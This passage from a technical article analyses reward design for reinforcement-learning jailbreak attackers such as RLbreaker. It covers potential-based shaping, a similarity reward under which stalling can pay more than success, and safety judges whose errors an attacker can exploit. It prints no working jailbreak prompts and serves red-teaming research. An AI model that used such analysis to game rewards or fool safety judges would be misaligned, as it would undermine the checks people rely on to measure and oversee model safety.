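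Three failed attacks on 17 × 24 illustrate this. The starting state has a potential of 0.2, γ is 1, and each attack fails on its third and last turn. As before, the potential is 0 after a refusal, 0.3 after an explanation of multiplication and 0.6 after a split.

| First two replies | First turn | Second turn | Third turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, refusal | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Explanation, split | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
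| Split, refusal | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.2 |

Every total equals the mean, so the update is zero, just as it is under the sparse reward.

The cancellation holds however the software weights the attempts. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studies a version where attempts with more turns count for more in the group's mean. Subtracting Φ(s₀) from every return also lowers the weighted mean by Φ(s₀), so the differences are still unaffected. If a group mixes attacks on different goals, the starting potentials may differ and no longer cancel exactly, which adds noise unrelated to the quality of the attacks.

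A partial reward can therefore separate failed attempts in this kind of training only if it changes their total rewards in a way that potential-based shaping cannot. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) describes such a reward for agents that write code. A failed attempt earns more if its code resembles the code of successful attempts in the same group. This can help only when a group contains at least one success, so it would not have helped the attackers that Yin and colleagues trained directly against GPT-5.6-Luna, none of which ever succeeded.

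### Credit for individual turns

Shaping has an effect only if the training method credits each turn separately. In the second attack in the table, the first two messages received rewards of 0.1 and 0.3, and the last received −0.6. A method that credits each message with the reward that immediately follows it would reinforce the first two messages even though the attack failed.

One common way to do this uses a *critic*, a model that estimates the value V of each state. The credit for an action is the reward plus γV(s′) − V(s). If the critic starts by giving every state a value of zero, only the shaping reward distinguishes one failed message from another at first. *PGPO* (2026) estimates the potentials from statistics on groups of attempts instead of using a separate critic, and converts the differences in potential between successive states into credit for each step. It applies the potentials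 to the credit rather than the reward. Bahrpeyma treats such methods as separate from reward shaping, so they need their own proof that the best policy stays the same.

Crediting each message with all the rewards that follow it is not enough for the attacker to learn from shaping which messages made progress. From any turn onwards, the remaining shaping rewards add up to minus the potential of the state in which the attacker wrote that turn's message, so a promising message and a useless one written in the same state get the same total from shaping. Reinforcement learning researchers call a number that depends on the state but not on the action a *baseline*. Mishra and colleagues show that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged. A good baseline does make individual updates less noisy, which can speed up training.

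The potential steers the attacker directly only when the method gives less weight to later rewards, and the theorem's protection is weaker in that case. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) reports an experiment on this trade-off in which Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned to choose which information to pay for before giving an answer. Models rewarded for the final outcome behaved most like an ideal planner, while those rewarded for immediate progress at each step behaved most like a greedy rule that looks one step ahead. A progress reward in potential-based form kept the models close to the planner.

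The experiment then varied how much credit an action received for later progress, from 0 (none) to 1 (full credit). Between 0.5 and 0.7, the models switched from mostly agreeing with the greedy rule to mostly agreeing with the planner. Conflicts between the progress reward and the best choice for the final outcome disappeared between 0.9 and 0.95. Outcome rewards and immediate progress rewards produced the same contrast in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model that received the task in words.

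These tasks were small and used hand-written progress scores, so the exact thresholds probably do not carry over to attackers, but the same trade-off applies. In the earlier example with two openings, the history chat had a shaping reward of 0.72 on the first turn and the split had only 0.09. An attacker that gets credit only for the next reply would choose the chat every time, because the offsetting loss of shaping reward one turn later would never count against that choice.

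### Using the same discount throughout

The shaping formula and the return must use the same γ. It is easy to get this wrong in group-relative training. A tester might take the shaping formula from a textbook, with γ set to 0.99, and add it to software that sums the rewards of all turns without discounting. For an episode of four steps with a final potential of zero, the shaping rewards then add up to

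[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] − Φ(s₃)

Each intermediate potential appears once multiplied by γ and once with a minus sign, so the total is

−Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + Φ(s₂) + Φ(s₃)]

The second term depends on which states the attacker passes through. When potentials are positive, it penalizes every turn the attacker spends in a promising state.

With γ = 0.9 in the shaping formula, the three failed attacks in the table no longer have equal totals. The attack that got two refusals has −0.20, the one that got an explanation and then a split has −0.29, and the one that got a split and then a refusal has −0.26. Only the attack that got two refusals is above the mean of −0.25, so the update reinforces it. The standard group-relative update divides each total's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, which is only about 0.04, so this attack gets a value of about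 +1.3. Adding 0.1 to the standard deviation, as Liu and colleagues do, would reduce this to about +0.4.

The size of the error depends on episode length. If no potential exceeds 1 and γ is 0.99, the leftover term is at most 0.04 for a five-turn attack. For a 100-step attack on a browser agent, it can reach 0.99, which would nearly cancel a reward of 1 for success.

The opposite mistake is to discount the return but leave γ out of the shaping formula. The leftover term is then

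(1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃)]

With positive potentials, this is a bonus for staying in promising states, and it can make a long, unsuccessful conversation more attractive.

For training without discounting, the shaping reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). *HarnessMDP* (2026), a paper on learning to control the software around a language-model agent, proves policy invariance for this case, assuming a fixed number of steps and a final potential of zero. The same form would suit the setup in *EPO* (2025), where agents act over many turns with γ = 1 and get a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end.

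Clipping can also break the cancellation. If the software replaces negative rewards with zero on each turn, it removes the penalties that offset the gains, which brings back the attacker's bonus for provoking refusals.

### Attackers that never find the best policy

When the setup meets all these conditions, shaping lowers every policy's expected return from a given starting state s₀ by the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the whole ranking of policies from that state is preserved. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) extends this to training with many starting states, where every policy's expected return falls by the average potential of those states.

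For an attacker with many goals, this average is the same for every policy only if the attacker's policy doesn't affect which goals it gets. If a tester also trains the goal generator, using the attacker's shaped return as its reward, the generator could raise that reward by picking goals with a low starting potential, even if they were no easier to achieve.

Skalse and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning in practice often fails to find the best policy, which is a reason to preserve the full ranking of policies. A small attacker model, for example, may be able to carry out only some strategies. If the shaping is correct, the best of those strategies under the base reward is also the best of them under the shaped reward.

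A bonus without the potential form can fail this test even when it leaves the overall best policy unchanged. In the earlier example, a bonus of 0.05 for starting the history chat did not change the best opening, because the split returned 0.9. But for an attacker too weak to ever get the split, the history chat and a blunt request that the target refuses are both worth 0 under the base reward. With the bonus, this attacker learns to prefer the chat, even though it is no closer to a success.

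The argument also covers attackers that pay a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Mishra and colleagues note that the full group-relative method includes such a penalty. If J is a policy's expected return, D its distance from the reference model and β the weight of the penalty, the attacker maximises J − βD. Shaping changes this to

J − Φ(s₀) − βD

The penalty depends on the policy, not the reward, so subtracting Φ(s₀) doesn't change which policy best balances return against drift. Skalse and colleagues proved a closely related result for agents that get a bonus for keeping their choices random.

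### The base reward still determines the best attack

All of these guarantees are relative to the base reward. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, a small model compares pairs of images to judge which is closer to the goal. It makes mistakes, but they do not change the best policy because its judgements enter only through the potential. This works because the environment provides a separate base reward for reaching the goal. Using the same judgements as the reward itself would be riskier.

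Testers of language models often have no such signal and use a judge's verdict as the base reward. Suppose the judge flags any reply that contains a calculation. Attack X gets the correct answer to 17 × 24 in 20% of attempts and a refusal in the rest. Attack Y never gets it, but in 60% of attempts the target works out 12 × 12 instead. Under this judge, X has an expected return of 0.2 and Y has 0.6. Correct shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from both, so Y still has the higher return.

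Y therefore leads X by 0.4 under every potential function, including one that perfectly measures progress towards 17 × 24. If the potential instead comes from the same judge and shaping speeds up training as intended, the attacker learns Y sooner. For X to overtake Y, the tester has to correct the verdict used as the base reward.

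## Similarity to a reference answer as the reward

Shaping preserves whichever attack the base reward ranks first, so a tester needs to know which attack that is. Several trained attackers use the same graded score, which measures how closely the target's reply resembles a *reference answer*, a text prepared in advance that answers the same question. The score takes little compute and gives every reply a number, even when the attack fails. Later papers take it from RLbreaker, the attacker that Chen, Nie and colleagues (2024) presented in *When LLM Meets DRL*.

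### The angle between two texts

A *text encoder* is a model that turns a text into a long list of numbers, its *embedding*. Encoders learn to give texts with similar meanings embeddings that point in similar directions. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely the directions of two embeddings u and v agree:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| |v|)

Here |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if the embeddings point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling every entry in either list doesn't change the similarity.

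The score compares whole texts and does not check facts. Suppose the reference answer for the arithmetic target is a worked solution that arrives at 408. A reply with the same steps but the answer 398 differs from it by a few digits, so it probably scores very high. A reply of only "408" is correct but looks much less like the reference.

### Why RLbreaker compares replies with a reference

At each step, RLbreaker's agent picks one of five kinds of rewriting, a helper model rewrites the prompt that way, and the target answers the new prompt. The reward for the step is the cosine similarity between that answer and a reference answer. Chen and colleagues generated the reference answers with a version of the small open model Vicuna-7B that lacks safety training.

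Similarity to a reference answer is meant to measure whether the reply answers the question. A list of refusal phrases detects only refusals, and a harm detector detects only harmful content. Neither checks whether the content is relevant to the question, and the targets often produced harmful text about something else.

Their results support this criticism. GPTFuzzer, an older attacker that changes prompts at random and keeps the promising ones, uses a harm detector to decide when it has succeeded. Against Llama-2-70B, the detector counted 78.8% of the questions as successes, but GPT-4, acting as judge, counted only 15.0%. Checking for refusal phrases undercounted successes instead. On Vicuna-7B, GPT-4 judged RLbreaker successful on every question, but the phrase check counted only 32.5% as successes, because many replies contained a refusal phrase as well as an answer. When Chen and colleagues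 trained RLbreaker with the phrase check as its reward, its success rate as judged by GPT-4 fell on both targets they tried.

They also acknowledge that similarity produces false negatives, since a target can answer the question in a way that differs from the reference. They consider one reference per question sufficient because only training uses it, but false negatives harm training by giving the attacker a low reward for attacks that worked.

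Similarity to a reference answer also doesn't show whether the attacker is still asking the original question. Lee, Ni and colleagues (2025) argue in *xJailbreak* that an attack should not count if rewriting has changed the meaning of the request, even if the target gives a full answer. They have a language model compare the original and rewritten requests and score them −1 if unrelated, 0 if somewhat related and 1 if very similar. This score makes up 80% of their reward, and the rest depends on the embedding of the rewritten request. The target's reply does not affect the reward, so a faithful rewrite that is refused can earn as much as one that is answered. They check the reply separately when they measure success.

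### Why stalling can pay more than success

An RLbreaker episode ends after five steps, or earlier if the similarity exceeds 0.7, which counts as a success during training. The agent is trained to maximize the discounted sum of the similarity scores over the episode, so an early success loses the rewards from the remaining steps.

Suppose one attack reaches a similarity of 0.80 on the first step, which ends the episode with a return of 0.80. Another attack reaches a similarity of 0.69 on each of five steps and never succeeds. Without discounting, its return is 5 × 0.69 = 3.45.

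Chen and colleagues write the objective with a general discount factor γ, but its exact value hardly matters here. The second attack has the higher return whenever

0.69(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) > 0.80

which holds for any γ above about 0.14. With the common choice of 0.99, the returns are 3.38 and 0.80.

Without discounting, any similarity above 0.16 is enough if it lasts for five steps, so the score does not have to be close to the threshold. Refusals can score far higher. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a filter in front of Llama-2-7B rejected unnatural-looking prompts. AutoDAN, another attacker based on random changes, had no judged successes, yet the replies to its prompts had an average similarity of 0.60, which gives a return of 3.0 over five replies.

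An attacker with perfect control over its scores would still succeed eventually, because its best plan is to score 0.69 for four steps and 0.80 on the fifth, for a return of 3.56. Real attackers cannot time their successes so precisely, and for them the objective can favour a policy that never succeeds. For example, if policy A has a 50% chance of success on each step, and successes score 0.80 and failures 0.60, it succeeds in 97% of episodes and has an expected return of about 1.36. Policy B, which always scores 0.60 and never succeeds, has a return of 3.0.

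RLbreaker's training method extends this preference to individual actions. Chen and colleagues use no critic and credit each action with its return, because they found that a critic's inaccurate estimates did more harm than good. Without discounting, the first action in the five-step episode that earns 0.69 per step gets a credit of 3.45, while the action that succeeds immediately gets 0.80.

This is a property of the objective as the paper defines it, and the paper does not report that RLbreaker learned to stall. The agent also has little ability to stall deliberately, because its input is an encoding of the current prompt, without the reply or the step number, and it can only choose among five kinds of rewriting. It could still learn to avoid a kind of rewriting that often ends episodes early. The test results would not show this clearly, because in testing GPT-4's verdict ends the search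 and a failed attempt is followed by many others. The trained agent had more judged successes than one that chose rewritings at random, so any tendency to stall did not cancel the benefit of training.

The same incentive to stall exists in *TrailBlazer* (Yoon, Qian and colleagues, 2026), an attacker that keeps RLbreaker's reward and actions and adds a memory of earlier steps. *TrailBlazer* describes the shared framework as having the same five-step limit, 0.7 threshold and use of the raw return as credit. An agent that remembers past rewards could in principle stall more reliably than RLbreaker's.

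### The same score as a potential

A tester can keep the similarity score but remove the incentive to stall by using the score as a potential. The base reward is 1 on the step where the similarity exceeds 0.7 and 0 on all others. The potential of a state is the similarity of the latest reply. It is 0 before the first reply and, by the terminal-state rule, 0 after the episode ends. With γ = 0.99, the two reward schemes compare as follows.

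| Similarity scores in the episode | Return with summed similarity | Return with similarity as a potential |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 on the first step | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.69 on four steps, then 0.80 | 3.49 | 0.96 |
| 0.69 on all five steps | 3.38 | 0 |
| 0.60 on all five steps | 2.94 | 0 |

In the third row, the first step earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.69 = 0.68. The next three steps each earn −0.0069, and the last step earns −0.69 because the potential drops to zero. After discounting, these rewards sum to zero. An early success now has the highest return, and a late success has a slightly lower return only because of the discount.

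RLbreaker's state does not determine the similarity score that this potential needs. Chen and colleagues left the reply out of the state to save computation, the encoder compresses the prompt, and the target may answer the same prompt differently each time. Yoon and colleagues record the reward of each past step, along with features of the reply such as its length and whether it is a refusal. The simpler version of their method keeps these records unchanged in the state, so the latest similarity can serve as a potential. Their full method blends the records into a weighted summary, from which the latest score may not be recoverable. The software could still store the score separately, because the cancellation depends on the rewards it gives, not on what the agent observes.

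However, the potential-based version would teach an RLbreaker agent very little until its first success. RLbreaker credits each action with all the rewards that follow it, so this shaping adds the same amount to the credit for every action in a given state. Summed similarity favours rewritings that bring the reply closer to the reference, which is useful when the agent never succeeds, but it also gives the agent an incentive to stall. To get a learning signal without that incentive, the tester would have to combine potential-based shaping with a change to the training method, for instance by adding a critic.

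A bonus for success is a simpler repair, but it has to be large. Let V be the total reward for the step that succeeds, and suppose the attacker can succeed whenever it chooses. If it waits one step at 0.69 and then succeeds, it gets 0.69 + γV. Succeeding now is better only if

V > 0.69/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, V has to exceed 69, about 86 times the 0.80 that an immediate success earns without a bonus.

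Two other repairs keep similarity as the objective. The tester can run every episode for five steps, so that a success no longer cuts off later rewards. Or the tester can reward only the similarity of the last reply, which gives the immediate success 0.80 and the five-step stall 0.69γ⁴, or 0.66. This second repair still gives different rewards to different failures. Neither repair is potential-based shaping, so both are only as good as the match between similarity and success.

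### How similarity compares with judged success

For testing, Chen and colleagues replaced the similarity threshold with GPT-4's judgment of whether the attack succeeded, which they had left out of training because of its cost. They also report the average similarity, so the two measures can be compared. PAIR, in the table below, is an attacker that uses a language model to revise its prompts in response to the target's replies.

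| Target | Attacker | Average similarity | Judged success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | RLbreaker | 0.80 | 52.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | PAIR | 0.70 | 0.9% |
| Llama-2-70B | GPTFuzzer | 0.70 | 15.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | RLbreaker | 0.75 | 100% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | AutoDAN | 0.77 | 67.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | GPTFuzzer | 0.79 | 56.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | RLbreaker | 0.81 | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoDAN | 0.84 | 73.4% |
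| Vicuna-7B | PAIR | 0.68 | 71.9% |

On Llama-2-70B, RLbreaker leads on both measures, but PAIR's result raises doubts about RLbreaker's training threshold, which counts a reply as a success if its similarity is above 0.7. PAIR's average similarity is almost exactly 0.7, yet GPT-4 accepted fewer than 1% of its attacks. If PAIR's scores are spread evenly around their average, about half of its replies would have counted as successes in training, but the averages alone don't show how individual scores are distributed.

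On Mixtral, ranking the three attackers by similarity gives the reverse of their ranking by judged successes. A tester who selected by similarity would pick GPTFuzzer, which has the fewest judged successes of the three. Chen and colleagues attribute RLbreaker's lower similarity to answers that differ from the reference. They acknowledge these false negatives as a limitation.

Similarity scores also can't be compared reliably across targets. PAIR's similarity score was 0.68 on Vicuna-7B, where its judged success rate was 71.9%, and 0.70 on Llama-2-70B, where it almost never succeeded. RLbreaker's similarity was lower on Mixtral than on Llama-2-70B, although it succeeded about twice as often on Mixtral. This may be partly because targets refuse differently. A long refusal that discusses the topic shares much more vocabulary with the reference answer than a short apology does.

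These comparisons treat GPT-4's verdict as the better measure, which is reasonable but depends on how reliable the judge is, as the next section discusses. RLbreaker also stopped searching on each question when GPT-4 accepted a reply, after trying as many as 1,000 starting prompts for Llama-2-70B, so any reply that GPT-4 wrongly accepted counted as a success. The other attackers used their own stopping rules. When Chen and colleagues gave them all the GPT-4 rule on Llama-2-7B, the largest gain was from 50.3% to 57.8%, still well below RLbreaker's 74.1%. The stopping rule therefore explains little of the gap between attackers on that target.

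RLbreaker can do well even with a partly wrong reward. Chen and colleagues replaced some of the references with a refusal, so that for those questions the agent earned the most when the target refused. Judged success on Llama-2-7B fell from 74.1% to 72.5% with 10% of the references replaced, and to 71.3% with 20%. They conclude that the agent can learn enough from the remaining questions. The search at test time probably helps too, since it tries up to 500 starting prompts on this target and GPT-4 picks out the successes. An agent with only five actions also has limited room to exploit errors in its reward. A language model that writes its own attacks has far more, so it may not tolerate bad references as well.

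### Dense and sparse versions of one proxy

Mohammedalamen and colleagues compared dense and sparse rewards using the RLbreaker framework. According to the main text of their paper, the dense reward is the average similarity between replies and references, and the sparse reward is 1 when the similarity exceeds 0.7. They trained each attacker with five random seeds on 20 questions. A reply counts as a success if its similarity is at least 0.7 and it contains no refusal phrase. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

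| Target | Success, sparse reward | Success, dense reward | Average similarity, sparse | Average similarity, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.4% (26.5–38.2) | 36.8% (35.2–38.4) | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.4% (28.8–34.0) | 35.2% (33.8–36.6) | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.1% (57.2–69.0) | 46.4% (44.6–48.2) | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Tiny-aya | 59.2% (54.5–64.0) | 49.4% (47.4–51.3) | 0.68 | 0.66 |

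The dense reward does slightly better on the two Llama models, but the intervals overlap. The sparse reward does better on the other two models by a larger margin, and the intervals are well apart.

The similarity columns do not fit the explanation by Mohammedalamen and colleagues that a dense reward may mislead the attacker on easier targets. An attacker misled by a reward should still score well on it. But on Qwen3-4B, the attacker trained with the dense similarity reward reached an average similarity of only 0.57, while the one trained with the threshold reached 0.65.

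The formulas in the paper's appendix suggest another explanation. The agent attacks several questions at once, and the dense reward is the *highest* similarity among them, divided by the maximum number of steps. One reply close to its reference would then earn nearly the full reward even if the target refused all the other questions. The sparse reward is the share of questions on which the similarity exceeds 0.7 and the reply contains no refusal phrase. This is practically the definition of the success rate in the table, and with several questions it takes values between 0 and 1, so it is less sparse than its name suggests. If the experiments used these formulas, the sparse-reward attacker trained on the final measure, while the dense-reward attacker trained only on its best reply. That could explain why the sparse reward did better wherever successes were frequent enough to learn from.

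The dense reward always did better in the tests with safety filters. Every blocked attempt in these tests gets the same fixed refusal, so two blocked attempts on the same question get the same score. The dense reward's advantage therefore probably comes from replies that pass the filter but score below 0.7. These runs were limited to 10,000 training steps, so they show which reward trains the attacker faster but may not show which produces the better attacker in the end.

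Further experiments added a one-time bonus of 10 or 20 to the dense reward for reaching a similarity threshold. The bonus brought no measurable gain on any target, and on Qwen3-4B the attacker did slightly better without it. This is weak evidence about stalling, because the paper describes episodes that run for a fixed number of steps, so success would not cut off later rewards.

Another variant subtracted 1 from the similarity at every step, making all rewards negative. In episodes of fixed length, this lowers every return by the same amount and cannot change the best policy. The attackers still did worse, most clearly on Qwen3-4B, so the drop in performance must come from the training process. If episodes could end early, the same subtraction would discourage stalling. Without discounting, the immediate success from the earlier example would return −0.20, and the five steps at 0.69 would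 return −1.55.

The paper's conclusion that dense rewards and long episodes are the main drivers of success holds for only some of the targets. Longer episodes helped against the two Llama models, made little difference against Tiny-aya and did worse than five-step ones against Qwen3-4B. The rewards and the success rate also use the same similarity score, so a useless reply that is credited in training is also credited in the results. Mohammedalamen and colleagues left out language-model judges because they doubted the judges' reliability under attack, so the study has no second measure to check the similarity score against.

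The references are another source of error. Mohammedalamen and colleagues note that their version of Vicuna may have refused some questions even without safety training, which can inflate the success rate. If the reference is a refusal, a refusal by the target will be similar to it. The phrase check removes the obvious cases, but a reply that politely changes the subject can pass if it contains none of the listed phrases. The dense reward has no phrase check, so training would reward refusals too.

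In the one successful attack that the paper documents, the high score is weak evidence of harm. The question was how to teach children to access and use firearms, and Llama-3.2-1B refused the plain request with a similarity of 0.35. During the attack, one reply scored 0.78 and counted as a failure, and a later reply scored 0.93 and counted as a success. In the published part of the successful reply, the model tells parents to check local laws, store guns safely, treat every firearm as loaded and find a qualified instructor, which is ordinary safety advice. The attack did end the refusal, and the reply evidently resembled the reference, but the reference presumably contained much the same advice. If so, even a perfect match would not have shown that the target produced anything dangerous.

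## A judge's score as the reward

A reward based on similarity to a reference answer gives a low score to a successful jailbreak that doesn't resemble the reference. A judge model avoids this problem because it grades the reply itself, and several of the attackers described so far train on a judge's score. But judges make mistakes, and an attacker that tries often enough, or that trains on the score, may find inputs that trigger those mistakes.

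The target writes the text that earns the reward, so the attacker can exploit a judge's error only by finding inputs that make the target produce text the judge overrates. For example, the judge that flags any calculation accepts 12 × 12 from the target in place of 17 × 24.

### How a judge produces a score

A *safety classifier* is a model trained on labelled examples to separate harmful text from harmless text, and it usually outputs a probability. *Active Attacks* (2025) uses a classifier's probability that the reply is toxic as the attacker's reward. Guo and colleagues count a turn as a success if a small classifier named HarmAug-Guard gives it a probability above 0.5. Both classifiers take the attacker's message as input along with the reply, so harmful wording in the message could raise the score of a harmless reply.

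A *prompted judge* is a general-purpose language model given written grading instructions. Padmakumar and colleagues had a large model write a rubric for each goal, then had either Qwen3-8B or the target apply it. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, GPT-4.1 grades both the attacker's message and the target's reply. The message's grade drops to nearly zero if the message departs from the goal, which discourages the attacker from switching to an easier request.

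Many classifiers are themselves language models that answer "Yes" or "No", so both kinds of judge can produce a graded score in the same way. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, takes the probabilities that the judge assigns to the two answers and computes

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

A judge that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and "No" a probability of 0.1 yields a score of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. For judges that grade from 0 to 9, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) averages the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities. If the judge gives a 2 with probability 0.6 and a 7 with probability 0.4, the reward is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 7 = 4. Like other dense rewards, such scores can distinguish one failed attack from another, but they also reward an attacker for making the judge less sure of a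 correct "No".

A tester has to choose a cut-off to report a success rate from graded scores. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o grade 1,040 replies on a scale from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when grades of 3 and above counted as successes and 1.3% when only 5s did.

### Judges disagree about the same replies

These replies came from two Llama models attacked with GCG, an older automated method. The study's first author labelled all of them and judged 48 (also 4.6%) harmful. Wan and colleagues compared eight automated scorers with these labels. The table gives the results for four of them, with precision calculated from their error counts.

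| Scorer | Replies flagged | Harmful by human label | Precision | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching of refusal phrases | 68 | 41 | 60% | 7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 45 | 69% | 3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 27 | 82% | 21 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 13 | 22% | 35 |

OpenAI Moderation, a general content filter, gives a success rate of 5.6%, close to the human figure. The rates are close because the 45 harmless replies it flagged nearly offset the 35 harmful ones it missed. If its flags were used as the reward in training, 45 of every 58 rewards would go to failed attacks. On Llama-3-8B, almost all of the harmless replies it flagged were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons, so an attacker could earn rewards by provoking such refusals.

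Some of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. Llama-3-8B answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier treated it as parody. Of the 76 red-teaming papers Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Wan and colleagues' own labels come from one person using one written definition, so a "false alarm" in the table means that a judge's label differs from that person's.

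The choice of scorer can reverse a comparison between models. The attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama-2-7B and 5.0% of requests to Llama-3-8B according to the human labels, a difference well within chance. The success rates are 4.4% and 1.9% with the HarmBench classifier, and 3.5% and 7.7% with OpenAI Moderation.

Gao found that classifiers and prompted judges fail in opposite ways. The test compared the HarmBench classifier with three small language models prompted to act as judges, using 596 replies, each labeled by three people. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags. The last column shows the success rate each judge would have reported. Gao's figures imply that about 45% of the replies were harmful.

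| Judge | Precision | Detection rate | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

In Gao's test, the classifier flags too many replies as harmful, and the prompted judges miss many harmful ones. Gao recommends classifiers for scoring, but the pattern may not hold for other replies or better judges. The HarmBench classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies in Gao's test but only 56% in Wan and colleagues' test. Gao used the set of replies that the classifier's developers had built to validate it. In Wan and colleagues' test, most of the classifier's misses on Llama-3-8B were answers to requests for misinformation. The judge that came closest to Wan and colleagues' labels was GPT-4o, prompted with a yes-or-no question and stated criteria.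 Gao's prompted judges had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and Gao did not tune their instructions.

Gao also took replies that a judge had correctly flagged and added harmless text around the harmful content, without changing that content. At least one such addition reversed the prompted judges' verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases, compared with 3.4% for the classifier. The classifier did much worse against a search that used the classifier's own weights, which reversed 21 of 30 verdicts. Two annotators checked 80 of the replies whose verdicts had been reversed, and after Gao settled their five disagreements, all 80 still counted as harmful. An attacker trained with such a judge would get no reward for real successes that the target wraps in polite or cautious language.

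### When real successes are rare

False alarms do the most damage against a well-defended target. Suppose an attack succeeds on 0.1% of attempts, and the judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures. Out of 100,000 attempts, the judge flags 90 of the 100 successes and 1,998 of the 99,900 failures. Only 90 of the 2,088 flagged replies are real successes, a precision of about 4%.

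A false-alarm rate of 2% is optimistic for some judges. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) tested six prompted judges on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The judges caught between 79% and 89% of the harmful requests. GLM-5.2 wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless ones, and Jev, a fast, cheap commercial judge, flagged 27%. These judges graded requests instead of replies, so their error rates on replies may differ.

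Now suppose the tester makes 100 attempts at each request and counts the request as broken if the judge flags at least one reply. Each attempt has a 2.088% chance of a flag and a 0.1% chance of a real success. Over 100 independent attempts, the chances of at least one flag and of at least one real success are

1 − (1 − 0.02088)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.88

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10

The tester would report a successful jailbreak on 88% of requests, although only about 10% have a real one. If the software stops at the first flagged reply, that reply is a real success about 4% of the time, so the software finds a real success on only about 4% of requests.

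Repeating an attack doesn't change it, but each attempt gives the target another chance to fail and the judge another chance to be wrong. Even with a perfect judge, the success rate in this example would rise from 0.1% with one attempt to 10% with 100. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that repeated sampling changes what the rate measures, so a rate from 100 attempts is not comparable with a rate from one.

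The 88% depends on false alarms being spread evenly over requests. If a tenth of the requests had a false-alarm rate of 20% and the rest had none, the average would still be 2% and the precision on single attempts would still be 4%, but after 100 attempts the judge would have flagged only about 18% of requests. The tester therefore needs to know which requests cause false alarms as well as the average false-alarm rate.

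### Correcting a reported rate

Gao recommends that papers also report the success rate multiplied by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier in Gao's test, this gives 52.9% × 0.835 = 44.1%, close to the true 45.3%. For Qwen2.5-7B it gives 8.4% × 0.94 = 7.9%, because multiplying by precision removes false alarms but does not restore missed successes. Dividing by the detection rate restores them:

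true rate = reported rate × precision / detection rate

For Qwen2.5-7B, 7.9% / 0.174 gives the correct 45%.

Precision depends on how common real successes are, so the precision measured in one test may not hold in another. In Gao's test, the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless replies. If 1% of attacks succeeded and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, the measured success rate would be about 17%. Multiplying that by the precision from Gao's test, 0.835, would give 14%, which is still far above the true 1%.

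*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction that avoids this problem by using the error rates themselves. With d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate,

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (d − f)

In the example, this gives (0.1677 − 0.1595) / (0.974 − 0.1595), or 1%. The tester estimates d and f from a sample of replies with human labels, and the correction works only if the judge has the same error rates on the attack's replies as on that sample. The judge must also be clearly better than chance, because, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns, the result becomes unstable when d and f are close together. For example, if d is 0.55 and f is 0.45, a reported rate of 50% corresponds to a true rate of 50%. If the tester overestimates f by two points, at 0.47, the formula gives 37.5%.

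Both corrections apply to single attempts. In the example with 100 attempts, multiplying the 88% by the precision gives about 4%, the share of requests with a real success when the search stops at the first flag. The share with a real success anywhere among the 100 attempts is higher, at 10%.

### When judges do little better than chance

Under attack, judges' accuracy can fall very close to chance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) audited four judges using 6,642 human-verified labels on replies to harmful requests. The replies came from four target models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, which received plain requests and several kinds of attack. People rated the harmfulness of the replies on a scale, and the researchers reduced these ratings to harmful or harmless to compare them with the judges' verdicts.

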